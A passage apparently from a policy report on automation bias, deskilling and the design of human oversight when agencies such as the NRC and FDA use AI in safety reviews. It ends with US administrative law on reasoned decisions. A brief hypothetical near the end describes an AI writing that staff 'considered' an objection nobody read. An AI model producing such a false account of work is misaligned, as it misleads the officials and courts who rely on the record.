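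Stein also reports a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed hospital patients from written cases. Some saw output from an accurate AI model, which raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Output from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If these effects held for a mixture of good and bad output, the AI would have to be right in at least 72% to 80% of cases for the gains to offset the losses. But clinicians who saw such a mixture might learn to spot the bad output, or might come to trust the tool and check it less.

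### Why explanations help so little

In the Jabbour study, showing clinicians explanations alongside biased AI output did not produce a statistically significant reduction in the harm to their accuracy. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them. Agencies often hope that explanations will make a system's errors easier to catch.

Explanations add little to accurate output either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from May 2026, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. When the system also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced its prediction, accuracy was 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

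A highlighted area shows what influenced the model, but not whether the model was right. These experiments don't rule out a benefit from citations, which a reviewer can at least check against the source.

### Second reviewers and accountability

Regulators also rely on second reviewers to catch errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports a test of this with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs, all using an imperfect automated aid. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. The pairs did no better than the individuals on either measure.

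Someone who misses an average of 1.85 of six events has about a 31% chance of missing each one. Two people checking independently would both miss an event only about 10% of the time, so adding a second person should have cut the misses by about two-thirds. Perhaps each student relied on the other, or both relied on the aid. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, much as a second reviewer in an agency has their own files to finish.

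Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but had no effect on the number of events they missed. This makes sense because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, but when the system gives no instruction, they have to keep looking without a prompt.

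Accountability seems to help when people feel it themselves. According to Stein, the same researchers found that both kinds of error fell when people felt accountable, whereas following procedures alone did not offer the same protection. In a cockpit simulation, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis, and those pilots may simply have been more careful people.

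A later experiment was more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in simulated combat. They made more errors with a 60% reliable aid than with an 80% reliable one, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable. Together, the results suggest that an extra signature on a form will achieve little unless the signer believes the judgement is theirs.

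### Are experts with AI better than either alone?

AI can cause errors through automation bias, but its overall effect may still be positive. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

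The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. When the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

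For a regulator whose law requires a human decision, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and it favours using AI. The comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone shows what the agency may give up by having a person make the final choice. Most of the experiments involved choosing from a fixed list, the participants were often students or online workers, and the AI systems are now several years old. People working with AI did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, than on decisions, though their gain over the better of the two alone was not statistically significant. Drafting a review is more like writing than making a decision, but someone still has to decide whether the draft is right.

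The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. An agency could try to preserve that advantage by having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's.

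*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews more recent medical trials. The best result came from MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard process, in which two people read each scan. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced reading work by 44%. Between screening rounds, cancers appeared in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result shows that saving time did not lead to many more missed cancers.

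Evidence on open-ended reasoning is less favourable. In a randomised trial in late 2023, doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored 76% on difficult written cases, while doctors with only conventional resources scored 74%. Chance could easily explain that difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Stein cites a 2025 report of another trial, on chest pain, in which help from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. Access to a good model can clearly help experts, but it is not guaranteed to.

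Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, so they make fewer errors for experts to follow. But experts may check them less, which could make each remaining error harder to catch. If the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis still holds, giving experts the final say will reduce accuracy more on tasks where the model now outperforms them. Training alone may not stop experts from following a model's errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who had been taught about AI still followed wrong advice from a language model.

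### Rejecting good advice

The GPT-4 trial also suggests that experts can rely on AI too little, the opposite of automation bias. The model could have given the doctors much better answers than they submitted, so they must have asked it the wrong questions, misunderstood its answers or rejected good ones. The restaurant inspectors who overrode their lists may sometimes have rejected good advice too.

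In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite several studies in which people penalised algorithms more than humans for errors. A reviewer who remembers a tool inventing one reference might therefore ignore its next warning, even if the agency has since replaced the model. But distrust does not always prevent over-reliance. The students Skitka studied thought their aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

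Experts may also accept advice mainly when it supports what they already believe, which researchers in public administration call selective adherence. An inspector who distrusts a company might take a high risk score as confirmation and dismiss a low one as a flaw in the model. The inspector would appear to use the score even though it never changed a decision.

Even a good expert can miss a chance to improve their accuracy by accepting a model's answer only when it matches their own. Suppose a reviewer answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 62% of the questions, and on the other 38% the model will be right nearly twice as often as the reviewer. If the reviewer keeps their own answer whenever the two disagree, their accuracy stays at 70%, although they may feel more confident. The agency's log would record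 that the reviewer accepted 62% of the model's advice, which looks like a sensible mix of trust and scepticism.

### Loss of skill

An expert can catch a model's errors only while they can still do the work without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the best-known evidence that AI erodes skill, a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software for detecting polyps. Among examinations done without AI, the share that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before the software was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

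The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decrease was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors were affected. But chance can produce the same pattern, because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that factors other than AI might have influenced the results.

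Pedersen and colleagues ran a more direct test between 2021 and 2025. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists carried out 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with a system called GI Genius, then without it again. The shares in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm were:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

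The system helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it and had no significant effect on the experienced ones. After they stopped using it, neither group performed significantly better or worse than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients where these mattered.

The Norwegian study was also large enough to make a loss as big as the Polish one unlikely. The Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4% reduced the odds of finding a growth by about 27%, while the 95% confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors ran from a 24% reduction to a 12% increase. However, the two studies counted different growths, and the experienced Norwegian doctors each did only about 180 examinations with AI, over a period of months. Skill might decline after several years of use.

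AI might even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better results in later examinations by trainees who had learned with AI, but the study included only six endoscopists (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*).

Loss of skill in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven, and the evidence is a weak guide to other kinds of work. A doctor does hundreds of examinations a year, while a reactor engineer may review only a few applications, so the engineer has less practice to lose but also fewer chances to rebuild a skill. The risk may be greatest for new staff, who may never learn to find gaps in safety analyses if they have always had a tool to do it. An engineer who has spent 20 years finding such gaps will probably remember how.

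### What carries over to regulatory review

Most of these experiments gave people seconds or minutes to decide, whereas a licensing review can take months. Stein argues that this helps regulators because reviewers have time to return to the evidence, several people may examine the same issue, and they have to write down their reasons. An engineer who doubts an AI summary can read the original calculation the next day, but a pilot responding to a warning light doesn't have time for that kind of check.

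Slow work also has risks. Reviewers may spend months or years with a tool that is nearly always right and gradually stop checking it. Large files give them a strong incentive to read only what the tool selects. Reviewers at each layer may also assume that someone at another layer has checked the output. The experiment with student pairs gives reason for concern about this, although its task was very different. If a branch chief reads only the engineer's conclusion, and the engineer relied on an AI summary, the chief cannot catch what the summary omitted.

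The two kinds of error probably carry over from medicine to safety regulation better than the sizes of the effects. The NRC can't use the clinicians' 11.3-point loss to estimate how many flaws its engineers would miss, because the tasks, the tools and the time available all differ. Medical researchers can also score answers against a known diagnosis, but regulators often never learn whether a decision was right.

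There is little direct evidence on regulators, and most of it comes from inspections, such as the restaurant pilot and the Hangzhou trial. Stein notes that evidence from nuclear reviews is limited because agencies have only begun to use AI for them.

An agency could fill part of this gap by repeating the clinicians' experiment with its own staff. It could give reviewers old applications with known flaws, and randomly assign each reviewer an accurate AI summary, a summary that omits some of the flaws, or no summary. Reviewers would need days with the full file, as in a real review. If reviewers with the incomplete summary found fewer of the omitted flaws than reviewers with no summary, the difference would show how much the summary had replaced their own checking.

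## Review procedures that keep experts in charge

In the experiments on automation bias, telling people to verify the output made little difference. An agency can instead change what reviewers see, when they see it and what they have to record. Stein proposes five controls for nuclear safety reviews:

| Control | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Independent assessment before seeing AI output | Reviewers start from the AI's answer and follow it even when it is wrong |
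| Visible uncertainty and limits | A firm conclusion hides doubtful assumptions |
| Links to evidence | Reviewers accept claims that they can't trace |
| Periodic review without AI | Staff lose the ability to do the work themselves |
| Named responsibility and monitoring of reviewers' behaviour | Each person assumes that someone else has checked, and checking declines over time |

The NRC already has guidance on how people and automation should work together in the plants it regulates. Stein wants the agency to apply the same discipline to its own reviews.

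### Who looks first

An AI estimate can change an expert's answer substantially. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates with and without AI advice. On average, their estimates with AI were about halfway between their own unaided estimate and the AI's, so an expert who would have said 20% and was shown 40% would end up near 30%. Splitting the difference is reasonable if both estimates are equally good, but the experts moved towards the AI's advice whether it improved their answer or made it worse. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

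Under Stein's first control, an engineer reviewing containment leakage, for example, would read that section of the application and record a provisional conclusion with reasons before opening the AI's analysis. The engineer would then explain any differences between the two.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of having experts record a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output together with the image, while others saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not make the task take longer.

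Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's rarely changed it when the AI's differed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Answering first therefore protected them from the AI's mistakes partly by making them less open to its correct advice.

Doctors in a later trial were more willing to change their minds. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other answered first, then received a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed. The second group's average score rose from 75% before seeing the AI's answers to 82% afterwards. The first group averaged 85%, but chance could explain the 3-point difference between the groups. On the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI's answer raised the second group's score in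 52 cases and lowered it in 12, but the first group still did significantly better on these decisions.

When the AI is stronger than the reviewer, making the reviewer answer before seeing the AI's analysis may reduce accuracy. But it gives the agency a record of what the reviewer concluded alone, which the agency can't get from agreement rates. An auditor can use this record to see how often the AI changed the reviewer's mind and whether the changes were right.

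The AI's analysis has to be independent too. In the doctors' trial, the AI was instructed to analyse the case first, but its input included the doctor's answer, and its analysis showed signs of following that answer. An agency can avoid this by leaving the reviewer's conclusion out of the model's input.

Reviewers may also learn the AI's answer before they open the file. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see in their worklist whether the AI had classed a scan as normal, and some used this to decide whether to read the scan with the AI software. Similarly, if an NRC companion sorts an application's sections by how much review they need, engineers who see the list know part of the AI's assessment before they start.

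### Which findings to review independently

Independent assessment takes a lot of work because a qualified person has to go through the evidence from the beginning, so Stein would require it only for safety-significant findings.

Suppose an AI tool produces 200 findings on an application, 20 of which are safety-significant, and 5% of each kind are wrong. On average, one of the significant findings and nine of the others will be wrong. Suppose also that reviewers who see the tool's output first catch half of the errors, while independent reviewers catch 80%.

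| Findings reviewed independently | Significant errors missed | Other errors missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| The 20 significant ones | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| All 200 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Independent review of the 20 significant findings cuts the expected number of missed significant errors from 0.5 to 0.2, with a tenth of the work of reviewing all 200 findings this way. Reviewing the other 180 would catch errors at the same rate (2.7 extra errors, compared with 0.3 among the 20), so concentrating on the 20 makes sense only because their errors are more serious.

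The result also depends on sorting the findings correctly. If another ten significant findings were wrongly placed among the 180, reviewers would miss an average of 0.25 errors in those ten, more than they would miss in the 20 they reviewed independently. An engineer should therefore do the sorting, or at least check a sample of the findings the AI rates as minor.

The table covers only errors in what the AI reported. If the tool overlooked a weak pipe support, it produced no finding for anyone to review. Independent reviewers should therefore start from a section of the application, not from a list of the AI's findings.

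The catch rates of 50% and 80% are assumptions, and the real gap may be smaller for the most important findings. Fogliato and colleagues found that the AI had little influence on radiologists' judgements about critical or life-threatening conditions, perhaps because they were already more careful with those conditions. An agency could measure both rates on old applications before deciding where to require independent review.

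### Showing doubts and sources

If a tool reports only that a design meets its leakage limit, the reviewer has little to question. Stein wants such conclusions to come with their assumptions, how sensitive the result is to them, and how close it is to the limit. For example, the tool might report that the calculated leak rate is 4% below the limit but that a slightly higher building pressure would raise it above the limit, so the reviewer would know to check the pressure.

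The main difficulty is making sure the stated uncertainty is accurate. If a tool marks 100 conclusions as 90% certain and only 70 are correct, the label will mislead reviewers. Even an accurate label may not be enough. The veterinary radiologists saw a confidence score for every finding, and those who saw the AI's output from the start still relied too much on its wrong answers.

Stein also wants every AI finding to link to the rule, the source document and the factual claim behind it. These links are easy to generate, but following them takes time. At five minutes a link, checking all three links for each of 200 findings would take 50 hours, so reviewers will probably check only the findings that seem important or odd.

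Links between findings and their sources also make it easier to trace errors with a common cause. If an engineer discovers that the tool misread a table, they can search for every finding that cites it to see what else may be wrong. There seems to be no published trial of whether such links help safety reviewers catch more errors.

### Reviews without AI

Staff would do some reviews without AI to keep their skills. For a power uprate, they might review six of the roughly 120 technical areas this way, which would take 60 extra hours if AI normally saves ten hours on each. The agency would also have to maintain its older search tools and written procedures so that engineers could still get the evidence they need during these reviews.

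The NRC should choose the six areas at random, because managers under deadline pressure would be tempted to choose easy ones. It could then compare the results with those of AI-assisted reviews. If engineers working without AI regularly raised a type of question that rarely came up in the assisted reviews, the tool might be narrowing what reviewers look for.

No published trial seems to have tested whether such exercises preserve regulators' skills, and the evidence that AI erodes skill is mixed. The comparison would be useful even if AI had no such effect.

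### Named reviewers and records of disagreement

Stein's last control makes a named person responsible for each AI finding they approve. Naming someone is easy, but it won't help if that person lacks the time or training to check the finding. Stein gives the example of US Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003, who fired on a British and an American aircraft after the system had classified them as threats, killing three people. The crews formally made the decision to fire, but a later analysis found that their training had put too little emphasis on checking the system's classifications. It traced the problem to the system's development and the organisation's culture as well as to the crews.

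Reviewers should also record their doubts, the other explanations they considered and the cases where they disagreed with the AI. A useful entry would include the reviewer's provisional view, the AI's finding, the final conclusion and the evidence that decided it. Cases where the reviewer deferred to the AI are particularly important to record, because any displacement of expert judgement would appear there. Recording 40 disagreements at ten minutes each would take just under seven hours.

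These records are reliable only if the agency allows reviewers to be honest in them. If managers treat every challenge to the tool as a delay, reviewers will stop recording challenges, and the tool will appear to have improved. Stein recommends auditing the entries to check whether they have real content or merely follow a formula.

Agencies can also monitor how often reviewers accept or change AI findings. But a rising acceptance rate could mean either that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. To tell which, an agency needs some cases where it already knows the AI's output is wrong.

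### Planted errors

An agency can create such cases by inserting errors into AI output and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. In a licence review, the planted error might be an operating range presented as a safety limit, or a summary that leaves out the reactor protection system. A coordinator would keep a list of the errors and correct any the reviewers had missed before the agency made its decision. Using copies of old applications would avoid the risk of a planted error affecting a real decision, but reviewers would know they were being tested.

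Stein suggests that a declining catch rate could give early warning of automation bias. The difficulty is that it takes a lot of planted errors to detect a decline. Suppose reviewers catch 80% one year and the agency wants to know if the rate later falls to 60%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of errors it must plant in each period is about:

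(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

To detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, the agency would need to plant roughly 80 errors before the decline and another 80 after it. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 in each period. If the agency planted only ten a year, reviewers whose true catch rate had fallen to 60% would still catch eight or more in about one year in six.

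Planting more errors can also change the behaviour that the agency wants to measure. As CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) points out, people are more likely to miss errors that are very rare. Adding ten planted errors to 200 findings roughly doubles the error rate if the tool made ten errors itself, but raises it almost sixfold if the tool made only two. In the second case, reviewers may become much more alert than usual. A heavily seeded test therefore shows less about ordinary reviews when the tool makes fewer errors.

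An agency can pool results across branches and years, but that makes it harder to notice when one branch has stopped checking. Small tests are still useful for training, for which CIOMS suggests simulated errors, and they can also expose specific weaknesses. If all five engineers in a branch overlook the same missing safety system, their manager needs to correct that weakness, whatever the overall catch rate.

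### Matching oversight to risk

Agencies can't afford all of these controls for every tool. The CIOMS report on drug safety describes three forms of human oversight, using terms from European Commission guidelines:

- **Human in the loop.** A person can intervene in every decision, for example by confirming each code that the AI assigns to an incident report.
- **Human on the loop.** People help design the system and monitor its operation, for example by checking a sample of the duplicate reports it has merged.
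- **Human in command.** People oversee the system's wider effects and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

An agency can combine different forms of human oversight. Senior staff might decide to use AI to merge duplicate reports but not to judge whether a drug caused a death (human in command), and a data team might then monitor the merging (human on the loop).

CIOMS bases the choice of human oversight on how likely an error is, how easily someone would notice it, how much harm it could do and how much the decision depends on the output. If a tool misses some duplicates in a very large database, patients are unlikely to suffer, so monitoring may be enough. A missed signal for a drug that millions of people take could do great harm, even if it is very unlikely to happen. When the AI performs worse than people, or the case is ambiguous, CIOMS recommends that a person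 fully control the final output. An organisation that wants to use AI with nobody in or on the loop should justify this with a risk assessment.

Oversight can also change over time. An agency might begin by having people check most outputs, then check fewer as it gains confidence in the results. If a tool for identifying serious cases starts to miss some, staff might go back to reading every case it labels non-serious until they understand the problem.

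The agency should decide in advance how much evidence would justify fewer checks. If staff find no errors in a random sample of 50 outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. They would need about 300 outputs without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, assuming they notice every error.

An agency could also fall into circular reasoning, because CIOMS allows a risk assessment to take existing human oversight into account. The agency could rate a tool as low-risk because experts check every output, then reduce the checks because the tool is low-risk. To avoid this, it should reassess the risk as if the reduced checks were in place. CIOMS acknowledges little experience of testing people and AI together in drug safety, so the agency will probably have to collect its own evidence on whether the reduced checks work.

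### Expert panels when there are no data

Reviewers sometimes need a number that nobody has measured, such as how often a new type of valve will fail to close. A panel can estimate it through structured expert elicitation, which usually has four steps:

1. A facilitator defines the quantity precisely and gives all the experts the same evidence.
2. Each expert privately gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. They should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low one, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.
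3. The experts compare their estimates and discuss why they differ.
4. Each expert privately revises their estimates, and the facilitator combines them.

The private rounds make it harder for a senior or confident member to set the number for everyone. The discussion lets experts share relevant facts, such as a test failure that only one of them knew about.

The facilitator can average the final estimates or give better-performing experts more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that bases the weights on questions whose answers the facilitator knows but the experts do not. For the valve panel, these might concern failure rates of existing valves in unpublished test records. Suppose two experts answer 20 such questions:

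| Where the true answer falls | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below the low estimate | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Between middle and high | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Above the high estimate | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Expert B is badly overconfident, because 11 answers fall outside their ranges when only two should have. Cooke's method calculates how likely a mismatch at least as large as the expert's would be if their stated probabilities were correct. This probability is about 0.97 for Expert A and 0.00001 for Expert B. The method multiplies it by a score that rewards narrow ranges, and can exclude experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off. Expert B would have almost no influence, regardless of seniority.

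The weights are only as reliable as the questions used to set them, since an expert who knows existing valves well may still misjudge a new one. The facilitator can partly check this by calculating the weights from half of the questions and testing whether the weighted average predicts the answers to the other half better than a simple average does. Elicitation also takes a lot of expert time. Six experts working for three days would use 18 expert-days, so an agency would reserve it for a few numbers that could change a decision.

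AI can help before the first round by finding test reports and records of similar failures, but it should not provide an estimate. The experts should be able to add their own documents, because a one-sided selection could influence them as much as an estimate would.

If the agency also wants an estimate from the AI, the facilitator should obtain it without giving the model the panel's figures, and withhold it from the panel until all the experts have submitted their first estimates. The experts can then discuss it as they would another expert's estimate. Comparing their first and second estimates will show how far they moved towards the AI's, although the discussion may explain some of the movement.

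The AI could also answer Cooke's test questions and receive a weight based on its performance, but only if the answers were missing from its training data and from any documents it could search. Otherwise its score would be inflated and it would get too much weight. ClinGen excluded training variants when it calibrated genetic prediction tools to avoid the same problem.

### Does human oversight legitimise bad tools?

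Ben Green (2021) argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies also legitimise faulty tools, because an agency can say that a person will catch the errors. If a tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to oversee it.

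The issue has become more pressing since Green wrote. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US government, in both White House policy and state legislation.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision at hand and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if the public approved.

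The NRC could probably justify using its uprate companion to search for documents, because engineers can read what it finds. Using it to sort sections by how much review they need would be harder to justify, because the agency has not published evidence on how often engineers notice a section in the wrong category. Stein's controls seem sensible, but that would not be enough to meet Green's standard. Green accepts that making a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's output can help, but the agency would still have to show that doing so helped its own reviewers.

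Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so. But they think agencies can design it better, and would judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also want several layers of oversight. One person might correct individual outputs while developers look for patterns of error and compliance staff enforce the rules. This answers the complaint that policies expect too much of one reviewer, although the framework is not evidence that the layers work.

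*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) focuses on improving the user interface rather than reducing automation. A better interface may help reviewers notice errors, but it can't make an unsuitable tool suitable, which is the other half of Green's objection.

A stronger reply is that agencies rarely have to prove that their existing methods work. Suppose engineers miss 30% of serious flaws without AI and 20% with it, even though they often fail to correct the tool's mistakes. Banning the tool until the agency had proved that its oversight worked would leave more flaws undetected. But the agency can't know these figures without testing, and it can do much of the testing on old applications, where a mistake would not affect a licence.

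Public approval could also be slow, especially when suppliers update their models several times a year. An agency could instead seek approval for a particular use and the test that every version must pass, then publish each version's results. A tool that can reduce scrutiny, as the companion does when it marks a section for lighter review, should be tested before use. A tool that only finds old inspection reports could go into use while the agency is still collecting evidence.

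## Legal duties to give reasons and answer for decisions

Agencies can largely choose their own review procedures, but they may have to defend the resulting decisions in court. Judges ask whether the agency considered what it had to consider and gave reasons that follow from the evidence, but they don't redo the science.

### What a US court asks for

The leading American case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the federal road safety agency withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because it had come to doubt that the belts would do much good. The Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

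Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its decision is unlawful if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Courts judge the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later.

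An agency may rely on a model if it can explain why the model suits the case. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), a federal appeals court overturned the EPA's classification of an industrial chemical, MDI, as a high-risk pollutant. The EPA had used a generic model of how pollutants spread through the air without justifying its use for a chemical that behaves as MDI does. An agency that used machine learning would similarly need to explain what data the model uses, how well it performed in tests, and whether those tests included cases like the one at hand. It is unclear how much of the model's internal workings a court would also expect the agency to explain.

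Courts give agencies the most leeway on scientific predictions within their special expertise, a principle the Supreme Court applied to the NRC in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). If a reviewer adopted a model's prediction without examining it, a challenger could argue that the court had no expert judgement to defer to.

### An objection lost in a summary

Suppose the FDA is considering refusing a drug because three trial patients developed liver damage. The company sends a 600-page response, and one page shows that two of the three had hepatitis before their first dose. The reviewer reads only an AI summary that leaves this out, and an official signs a refusal that blames the drug for all three cases.

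A court could find the refusal unlawful without learning that the FDA had used AI, because the page is in the agency's file and directly undermines the stated reason, yet the refusal does not address it. The official's signature shows who is responsible for the decision, but not that anyone weighed the evidence.

Officials don't have to read everything themselves. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that whoever decides must consider the evidence, but that subordinates may sift and analyse it first. A human assistant who left out the hepatitis page would at least have read it, but if an AI summary omits it, it may be that nobody at the agency has read it.

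An omission does not make a decision unlawful if the omission was harmless. The FDA told makers of flavoured vaping products that their marketing plans were important, but to save time it refused many applications without evaluating the plans. An appeals court ruled against the agency. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court largely sided with the FDA but sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether ignoring the plans was harmless. The same question would arise if an AI tool steered reviewers away from part of each application, although this case did not involve AI.

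The refusal would be harder to challenge if the AI had also written that staff "considered the company's explanation and found it unpersuasive" when nobody had. Courts presume that officials did their jobs properly and rarely let challengers question them about how they reached a decision. A language model can produce a plausible reply to every objection in a file, and judicial review, which is good at catching missing reasons, is much worse at catching reasons that no official thought through. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications rather than better decisions.

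### Warnings from rulemaking

Most current legal warnings about AI concern rulemaking, in which an agency proposes a general rule, invites public comments and must respond to the significant ones. Former federal officials say courts may overturn rules that agencies prepared with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest of a Bloomberg report. The CDC uses generative AI to classify each comment as supportive, opposed or neutral, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

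Sorting comments by sentiment can hide the ones that matter most in court. A power company might support a rule but point out that one of the rule's tables uses outdated earthquake data, and the software would count the comment as support. Summaries can also leave out important objections. If 10,000 comments contain 12 material objections, and a summary has a 95% chance of including each one, the chance that it includes all 12 is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The agency would miss at least one objection almost half the time, and leaving one unanswered may be enough for a court to overturn the rule.

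Challengers often can't tell whether an agency used AI. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), Ohio State University law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-written text can pass undetected. This may be one reason why no US court appears to have overturned a rule or a licence because an agency used AI to prepare it. The lack of disclosure mainly hinders complaints about the AI itself, since someone whose objection went unanswered can sue over that without knowing why it happened.

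Unlike rulemaking, licensing concerns one applicant and one file. The applicant knows what it submitted, so it is well placed to notice if the agency overlooked something in its favour, but it has no reason to complain if the agency overlooked a weakness.

### The US rules for high-impact AI

Federal agencies must also follow instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, covers independent regulators such as the NRC. The NRC describes its AI plan as a response to the memorandum (NRC, 2025).

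The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, health, safety or critical infrastructure. For these uses, agencies must:

1. test the AI before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review, and which the official accepting the risk must sign;
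3. monitor performance;
4. train the people who use it;
5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were doing all this, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

OMB presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision. These uses include food safety mechanisms, safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, and the design or testing of equipment whose failure would endanger people. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

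A tool is still subject to the requirements when a human makes the final decision. But the agency judges whether the tool's output is a principal basis for that decision. The NRC could argue that a companion's sorting of an uprate application only helps engineers organise their work. Whether that is true depends on how often engineers look closely at the sections it marks for lighter review. The federal personnel office has already taken a narrow view for hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), it told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact.

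Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption matters at the NRC because most of its AI uses other than SimplifAI were still pilots in March 2026, and staff have tested the uprate companions on current applications.

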